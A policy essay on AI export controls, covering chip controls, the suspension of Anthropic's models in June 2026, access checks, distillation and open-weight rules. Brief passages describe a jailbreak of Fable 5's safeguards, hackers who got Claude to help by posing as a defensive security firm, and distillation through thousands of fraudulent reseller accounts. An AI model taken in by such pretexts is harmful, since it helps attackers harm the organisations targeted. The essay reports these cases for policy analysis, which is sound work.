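American chip controls need foreign help, since TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML is in the Netherlands and two of the three memory makers are in South Korea. The United States gets part of this help by claiming jurisdiction over foreign products made with American technology, and it has had to negotiate for the rest. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American pressure.

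A much larger coalition, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), did something similar during the Cold War. It began work in Paris in 1950, and its members eventually included Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO. They kept common lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and any member could veto an exception. CoCom had no treaty or inspectors. Each government enforced the lists under its own law, as strictly as it chose.

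CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls against communist countries, lasted until 1994 even though it cost its members business, but they quarrelled throughout. During the Korean War, the United States persuaded them to restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. After the war, Britain thought this made little sense because China could get the goods through Moscow. It abandoned the stricter list in 1957, and other members soon followed.

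Cheating also went unnoticed for years. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controllers. An employee of a trading firm involved in the sale wrote to CoCom, and the sale became public only in 1987, when the machines had been in use for several years. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Japan stiffened its penalties.

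When the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom lost its purpose and its members closed it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, lets each country decide what to license and includes Russia, so it is of little use for controls aimed at China.

CoCom's history suggests that a coalition can last for decades if its members fear the same country and the list of controlled goods stays fairly short. Chip controls need fewer countries than CoCom did because so few firms matter, but those firms also bear the losses. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. The third bill attached to the defence package, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their rules. Its sponsors have already softened the part on servicing. Britain's behaviour in 1957 is a reason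 to expect further softening, especially if Washington keeps approving American chips for China while asking the Dutch to give up sales there.

### Have the controls failed?

Critics of the controls can point to 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and supporters can use the same figures to show how little compute China has in total. Epoch AI's comparisons imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and that the world had about 22 million. The table adds Epoch's low, middle and high estimates of smuggling to China's legal supply.

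| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| China's total | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled share of China's total | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| China's share of the world total | 7% | 8% | 13% |

Even if smuggling supplied more than half of China's compute, the country would have only about an eighth of the world's. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which could be a large omission because renting was legal.

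The controls did not cause the whole gap. China's government chose to restrict the H20, and American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones on data centres anyway. But Chinese buyers paid up to double for smuggled chips, which they would not have done if they could easily have bought them legally. This is good evidence that the controls kept them from getting as many chips as they wanted.

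Whether that counts as success depends on what the controls were for. They have not kept China from training strong models. Moonshot's best open-weight model was about two months behind the leading public closed models when it came out in November. A run of 10^26 operations takes 25,000 H100s about four months, and even the low estimate of smuggled chips is enough for more than eleven such clusters. No plausible improvement in enforcement would reduce smuggling enough to prevent one run of that size.

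A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a developer can run, how many customers it can serve and how many copies of a model can work at once. Those limits matter a great deal in an economic or military contest, where having an eighth of the world's compute is much worse than having a third. They matter much less if the worry is that a developer somewhere will train one dangerous model or publish its weights.

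## Controls on access to hosted models

A company that can't get enough chips to train a leading model may still be able to use one that someone else trained. If the model is hosted, each request goes to the provider's computers, and the provider can refuse it.

A request to a hosted model normally arrives with a login or a secret key that identifies the customer. The provider can check the account, scan the request, run the model, scan the answer and keep a record of everything. It can also change the model for all its users at once. A regulator who wants to restrict the model therefore has to deal with only one company, whose machines hold the evidence of any violation.

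A lord whose tenants owed suit of mill had a similar advantage, though his miller saw only the people who came to the mill. Users of a hosted model are freer than those tenants because no law ties them to one provider, but switching can be harder. A tenant kept waiting for a day or two at the lord's mill could usually go to another, which would grind his grain about as well. A company that has built its product around one AI model may have to rewrite and retest much of the product to use another, and if the provider cuts off access, the company has no copy of the model to fall back on.

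### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block users from finding or exploiting such flaws.

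Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main order, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, or face criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

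Lutnick wrote that officials saw a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), summarises a fuller explanation from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that Sacks said made a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

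Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak was little more than asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws, and that this had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to every company. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that code.

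Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence. If the tests were right, the shutdown did not deprive attackers of any ability that Amazon had shown Fable to have. Officials may have feared that a more determined attacker could use a similar trick to unlock the skills that only Mythos had. Hoefer (2026) separates the two positions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. One would restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, and the other would restrict any model with a dangerous ability. The second is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could apply to nearly every leading model.

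Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking capabilities.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, in a second letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable remained unavailable until the department withdrew the whole order on 30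 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which the company said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable returned on 1 July.

### Is using a model an export?

The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which had also applied to encryption. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled plans to a Canadian colleague, that counts as an export to Canada. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

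Whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export depends on what the controlled item is. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| What counts as the export | Whom a licence rule would affect | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
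| Certain answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive those answers | Lutnick named no such answers, or any controlled item they would help to make |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Officials had long treated online services as outside the export rules |

Lutnick's order went as far as the last of these. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is too broad a reading of "release", because a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

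The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule exempts *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't count as a release for software, it shouldn't count as one for models. The argument is good but not decisive, because a company can gain a lot from distilling a model even if it never recovers the original.

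The department's own advice also weakens its case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies had widely relied on BIS's advice about remote computing, which let Chinese firms rent chips abroad. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the act, which would let BIS regulate such use. The vote suggests that most members thought BIS lacked the power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

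Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other lets BIS inform a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export because of a risk of military intelligence use. BIS has often sent "is informed" letters to stop sales of chip equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Lutnick's order applied worldwide, but the military intelligence rule covers only a short list of countries.

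On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department whether it had followed the consultation and public notice that the law requires for emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered at a hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

No court decided who was right. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. The department probably could have controlled the weights. Its claim to authority over every foreign user was much weaker, but the order still worked because Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution to test it. Although the federal review of new models is supposed to be voluntary, Kessler told the hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow that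 official path.

### What a provider knows about its users

A provider usually has a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, and none of these shows nationality. In these records, a French student in Boston looks much like an American one. Software that routes traffic through another country can also disguise the customer's location.

Checking passports would help, but not enough to satisfy an order like Lutnick's. If 100 million people use a model and a nationality check is right 99 per cent of the time, it gets a million of them wrong. Each foreigner it lets through could count as a criminal violation. Many people also use hosted models through other companies' products, so the provider may know the company that pays but not the person using the model.

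In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies similar to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that American companies renting out computing power, and their foreign resellers, would have to verify foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. A less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act, was introduced in June 2026. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department.

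While those proposals concern people who rent chips, some model providers have introduced checks of their own. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its advanced models through its API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other places it doesn't serve. Checking ownership can be harder than checking an ID, because one company can own another through a chain of subsidiaries.

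Identity checks work best when the provider has few customers and plenty of time to examine them. It can telephone every customer if it serves 100 hospitals and power companies, but not if it serves 100 million members of the public.

### Approved users and everyone else

Providers can avoid some of this difficulty by checking only the people who want the riskiest abilities. Anthropic, for example, kept its two tiers of access when it released version 5.2 in November. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, while Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards in both fields, is generally available.

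The safeguards on the public version inevitably block some honest work, because a program's owner and an attacker can use identical words to ask for its weak points. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block ambiguous requests and many that were probably harmless. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier that ended the June dispute blocked even more routine coding and debugging.

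Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of dangerous requests but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it will stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in a thousand is dangerous. If a provider knows it is dealing with a hospital's security team, it can switch off much of this screening for them.

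Tiered access resembles prescription because people who can show a professional need get something too risky to sell to everyone. Providers, like doctors and pharmacists, have to turn away people whose need they can't verify, including some who are telling the truth. Unlike a pharmacist, who can't see what happens to a pill after the patient leaves, Anthropic can watch how an approved organisation uses Mythos and end its access the same day. It can also repair a safeguard that users have learned to defeat, which Purdue could not do with OxyContin tablets already sold.

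Prescription divides responsibility better, though. The company that makes a drug doesn't decide which patients need it, and a doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose a licence. An AI provider makes the model, chooses who may use it and earns money from each user it approves. Opioid distributors had a similar conflict of interest and approved far too many orders. Reddie also notes that companies acting as gatekeepers have commercial incentives that don't always match the public interest.

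Letting the government choose who gets access creates a different problem, because an organisation left off the list may not know why or have anywhere to appeal. When Lutnick eased the order on Mythos 5, only organisations on his department's list got access. The same day, another developer released new models to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were.

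### False accounts, resale and distillation

A banned user can return under another name, buy access from a reseller, or lie about the purpose of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity company on defensive tests. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banned the accounts as it found them. It could do so because the hackers had to keep using its computers, but they had already done some of the damage.

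Distillation is a more lasting form of evasion. Once a developer has collected enough of a hosted model's answers to train its own model, a ban can't prevent the training, and the original provider has no control over the new model or its safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges between those accounts and Claude.

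| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and said the developers had bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. Google reported the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning.

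Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of customers asking similar questions or paying in the same way. Anthropic found these campaigns, but it can't know how many others it missed. It also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, and has advocated tighter chip controls on China.

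The price of the answers is not a major obstacle. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens and the provider charged $20 per million, 16 million exchanges would cost $320,000, about a quarter of one per cent of the $139 million that a training run of 10^26 operations might cost. But the answers don't replace the training run, because a developer still needs a strong model of its own before it can learn much from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably too few to account for much of its models' ability.

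Providers can slow distillation by limiting how much each account can use the model, hiding the model's full reasoning and closing suspicious accounts quickly. Unlike the theft of a file, distillation takes many separate requests, so stopping it partway still limits how much is copied.

### What lawful users lose

The June order did the most harm to people whom nobody suspected of anything. Legion told the court that it had built its platform around Fable 5. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion said each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. That may be exaggerated, since Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. A company that had relied on Fable for a year would have had a much stronger case.

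Losing access to Mythos mattered more because its users were defending computer networks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order.

Monitoring can put off customers even when a model is working. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this policy puts it at a disadvantage with customers. A law firm or hospital may be unwilling to leave confidential material on another company's computers for that long.

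Much of the damage in June came from the choice of remedy. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate response to them. A hosted model allows several milder responses. The government could have given Anthropic a week to block Amazon's technique, or asked it to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model in the meantime. Sacks's account suggests that officials asked for a fix first, but without a published procedure, outsiders can't tell how long they gave the company or what would have satisfied them.

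The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other models. Two days after the order, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that the order had realised the worst fears of people who worried about depending on another country's AI. An open-weight model is the obvious choice for these customers, because no government can switch off a copy that runs on their own server, but they have to accept a somewhat weaker model and pay for the hardware. There are no figures on how many customers switched because of the June order, and 18 days was probably too short for many to try.

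Criminals can also run a downloaded model on their own hardware, and they have more reason to, since nobody there records their requests or closes their accounts. The safeguards on a hosted model therefore keep from them only the capabilities that downloadable models don't yet have.

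## Controls on published model weights

When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it gave up the power to ban a user, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. A government that wants to control a published model therefore gains little by dealing with its developer and has to regulate other people instead.

Copies of model weights spread quickly. Kimi K3 is very large, but compressed to 1.4 terabytes it downloads in about 3.1 hours at one gigabit per second. If every holder passed on one copy every 3.1 hours, a single copy would become more than 1,000 in about 31 hours. File-sharing networks are faster still, because people can pass on pieces of a file before they have the rest.

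Releasing weights only to a select group may not keep them from spreading. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody put them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

Because downloaders can remove a model's safeguards, a regulator has to judge an open model by what it can do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version stayed below the level OpenAI considered high-risk. A developer whose model fails such a test could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model contains less knowledge that downloaders could misuse. But a determined user may be able to train that knowledge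 back in, or supply the model with documents that contain it.

### Whom could a ban apply to?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend largely on whom the ban applies to.

| Who must obey | What a law could require | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Tests or approval before release | A developer in another country publishes a similar model |
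| Download sites | Removal of listed models, or checks on who downloads them | File-sharing networks, foreign sites and altered copies |
| Companies that host open models | Identity checks, monitoring, or a ban on offering certain models | Running the model on private or rented chips |
| Business users | A ban on certain models in products or government work | Concealing which model a product uses |
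| Chip sellers and renters | Checks on customers | Smaller models, or chips the user already owns |

Most people get open models from a few websites, the best known being the American site Hugging Face. A site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and compressing the model changes nearly every number in it. To catch altered copies, the site would have to compare the weights themselves, which is more work but can succeed because a lightly retrained model usually stays close to the original. Even perfect screening at Hugging Face wouldn't affect copies on ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

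Cloud companies that host open models are better gatekeepers. Many businesses pay one of these companies to run a model on its chips instead of downloading the weights. The host has the customer's account and can refuse requests or keep records, much as the provider of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on open weights and recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the firms that provide access.

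A customer can avoid this kind of host by renting bare chips and loading the weights itself. The cloud company then knows who is paying but may not know which program is running. To find out, it would have to inspect the machines its customers rent, which a hospital or bank would probably not accept.

Business users have reputations and contracts to protect, so they will usually obey a ban if they know it applies to them. But they may not know, because a supplier can build a product on a Chinese model without telling them.

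The American government has previously restricted foreign software by regulating its sellers. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and from supplying updates after September. The department did not punish people who kept using the program, and had little need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Model weights keep working without updates, so the same approach would have much less effect on a model people had already downloaded.

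Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is the most obvious one, since even free weights need hardware to run on, but it is a chokepoint only for large-scale use. American rules allow Chinese companies remote access to about 760 H100s per data centre, enough to run dozens of copies of Kimi K3.

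### American rules on weights

The United States briefly had a rule that controlled weights directly. On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category, 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies would have needed a licence to send them to most countries. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open model.

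*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this exemption left most open development outside the controls. A developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them for the whole world. That is odd if the aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, but it fits with export law, which generally does not control published material. No open model was known to have passed the threshold when officials wrote the exemption, so it had little immediate effect.

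In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that it lacked the evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. That July its AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish more models.

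In the summer of 2026, attention turned to Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table" and mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

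Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by 15 October the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List. Zhou describes a narrower response that combined limits on government purchases with support for American open models. Companies also took their own measures. For example, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that could help them extract Claude's reasoning.

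Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might not have kept its models out of the United States. The list restricts what people may supply to a company, so Moonshot would have found it harder to get American technology, but Americans could still have downloaded Kimi K3. Treasury sanctions would go further by banning many dealings with the company. They would probably face a challenge under a 1988 law that stops presidents from using emergency economic powers to regulate trade in "informational materials". Federal courts relied partly on that law when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020, but it is uncertain whether the law covers model weights.

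### China's proposed export catalogue

On 16 October, the day after Zhou's article, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) announced plans to add 40 technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The list covers large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The ministry took comments until 15 November. Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register before transferring or licensing any of these technologies abroad, and must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

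The restricted category includes models with more than 2 trillion weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but the proposal does not cover technology that is already public. The ministry distinguishes several ways of providing restricted models to foreign users.

| What the Chinese company does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
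| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |

In answers published the same day, the ministry said that automatic licensing would let companies export almost as soon as they reported. Like the American rule of 2025, the proposal would therefore make it easier to give a model to everyone than to one foreign customer. An automatic licence is close to registration, and the government would mainly use it to learn what companies were about to release. But officials would then have a procedure in place if they later decided to refuse licences.

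The proposal is stricter about some abilities and uses. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, adds that companies could not export a model trained on "core" national data, whatever its size. It also reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under the interim rules and gone ahead with open releases.

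Like a compute threshold, a limit of 2 trillion weights is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, and a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion. The effect of the control will depend largely on how officials treat a general-purpose model that is very good at finding software flaws.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) explains why Beijing has tolerated open releases so far. They put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investors and staff to start-ups, and undercut expensive American models. They also suit companies that can't get enough chips to serve all their users. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, because the government watches the platforms where dissidents would have to reach an audience. A cyber threat to China itself seems more likely to change officials' minds. In July Xi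 Jinping, China's leader, called for both openness and measures against loss of control in the same speech, which Webster reads as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance the two.

### Opposition to a ban

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the American government against broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories have obvious commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models, and Microsoft rents computers to them. Many people with no commercial interest also oppose a ban.

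The best argument made by opponents of these controls is that Chinese models would replace the banned American ones. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a leading model, as an essay in Just Security points out, and many don't want to depend on an expensive closed one. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would switch to Chinese models, and China's progress might not slow at all. This is a strong argument against a ban on American releases, but it doesn't apply to a ban on Chinese models, which might even help American open developers at home.

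Another Just Security essay objects to export controls on open models because developers would have to check every downloader's identity, which would destroy the openness that makes the models useful. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse by people inside the United States. Both points seem right. Identity checks would burden a student who wants to experiment, and a single approved downloader could pass the file to everyone else.

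It is possible to oppose a ban on open models and still support some rules for them. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The American federal review takes roughly the opposite approach and reportedly exempts open-weight models.

### Are model weights speech?

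American courts have treated source code as speech since the encryption cases of the 1990s. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

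An opposing essay in Lawfare calls language models "models of expressive activity" and argues that they have a claim to be pure speech. If courts agreed, many restrictions would face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling reason and that no narrower rule would work. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights may have some First Amendment protection but that safety laws can still be constitutional.

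Rozenshtein is more persuasive about the weights themselves, because people can't learn ideas by reading the numbers. But most people download a language model to read what it writes, and Americans also have a right to receive information. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this right covers AI outputs regardless of their source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Banning a Chinese model because of its answers about Taiwan would look uncomfortably similar. A ban on any model that passes a test of hacking ability would be much easier to defend because, like the order against DeCSS, it would target what the program does.

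The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on TikTok gives the government only limited support for restricting Chinese models. The Court upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, and relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. But an American company can run a Chinese model on its own server without sending anything to China.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. That is sensible, because judges distrust rules that require a licence before publication more than any other kind. When Maryland required approval for films, the Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and carry the burden of proof. A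 law on weights with similar protections would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

### Searching private computers

A ban on possession would be very expensive to enforce. Running a small model on a laptop gives no outward sign. Even a server large enough to run Kimi K3 draws only about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. Police would have to rely on download records, informers or computers seized for other reasons.

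Suppose a million people hold a banned model and 100 of them intend serious harm. If each investigation costs $5,000, looking into 10,000 holders a year costs $50 million. Police who can't tell in advance who is dangerous will find, on average, one of the 100. Almost everyone else they investigate will be a student, a hobbyist or a small business.

Police could do better by following threats or suspicious purchases of laboratory supplies, but those leads would take them to a plot even if the model were legal. The ban would then mainly give prosecutors an easy charge, as a missing licence did against printers in Restoration London, with the same danger of selective prosecution.

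### Ordinary users, criminal groups and states

Rules for download sites and large hosts would probably keep a banned model from most people. Few would search foreign websites for it if they could get a legal model that was nearly as good. These rules would reduce casual misuse, such as fake images of classmates or simple scams, at least where legal models refused to help.

A well-funded criminal group could run the weights on its own server, rent chips through a front company or settle for a smaller model. Control over hosts would still slow the group down, raise its costs and limit how many copies it could run at once. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Such limits matter for a group that wants to attack thousands of companies, but much less if one copy answering a few hundred questions is enough to help someone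 make a pathogen.

Controls on published model weights would have little effect on states. A government with a computing centre can keep its own copy of any model it has downloaded, and American law can't make it delete that copy. Chip controls may limit the scale on which the government uses the model, but they don't stop it from using it.

Controls on the sites that host weights are not enough to prevent the worst harms, so the people most worried about those harms want restrictions before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. A government could require developers to test their models with the safeguards removed, and to offer a dangerous model only as a hosted service until defences were ready. Developers could also host a model that passed for a few months, to see how people misused it before they released the weights irreversibly. Users who need a private copy would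 have to wait, and smaller developers might not be able to afford the hosting.

Controls on publishing model weights work only on developers within their reach. Suppose five developers could publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one will is about 67 per cent. If the United States stopped two of them, the chance would fall to about 49 per cent, which is useful but mainly delays publication. If China stopped another two, it would fall to 20 per cent.

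Webster has no doubt that China's government can stop companies from releasing weights, and concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Under their October proposal, officials would learn of the largest releases in advance, but the proposal as written would let nearly all of them go ahead.
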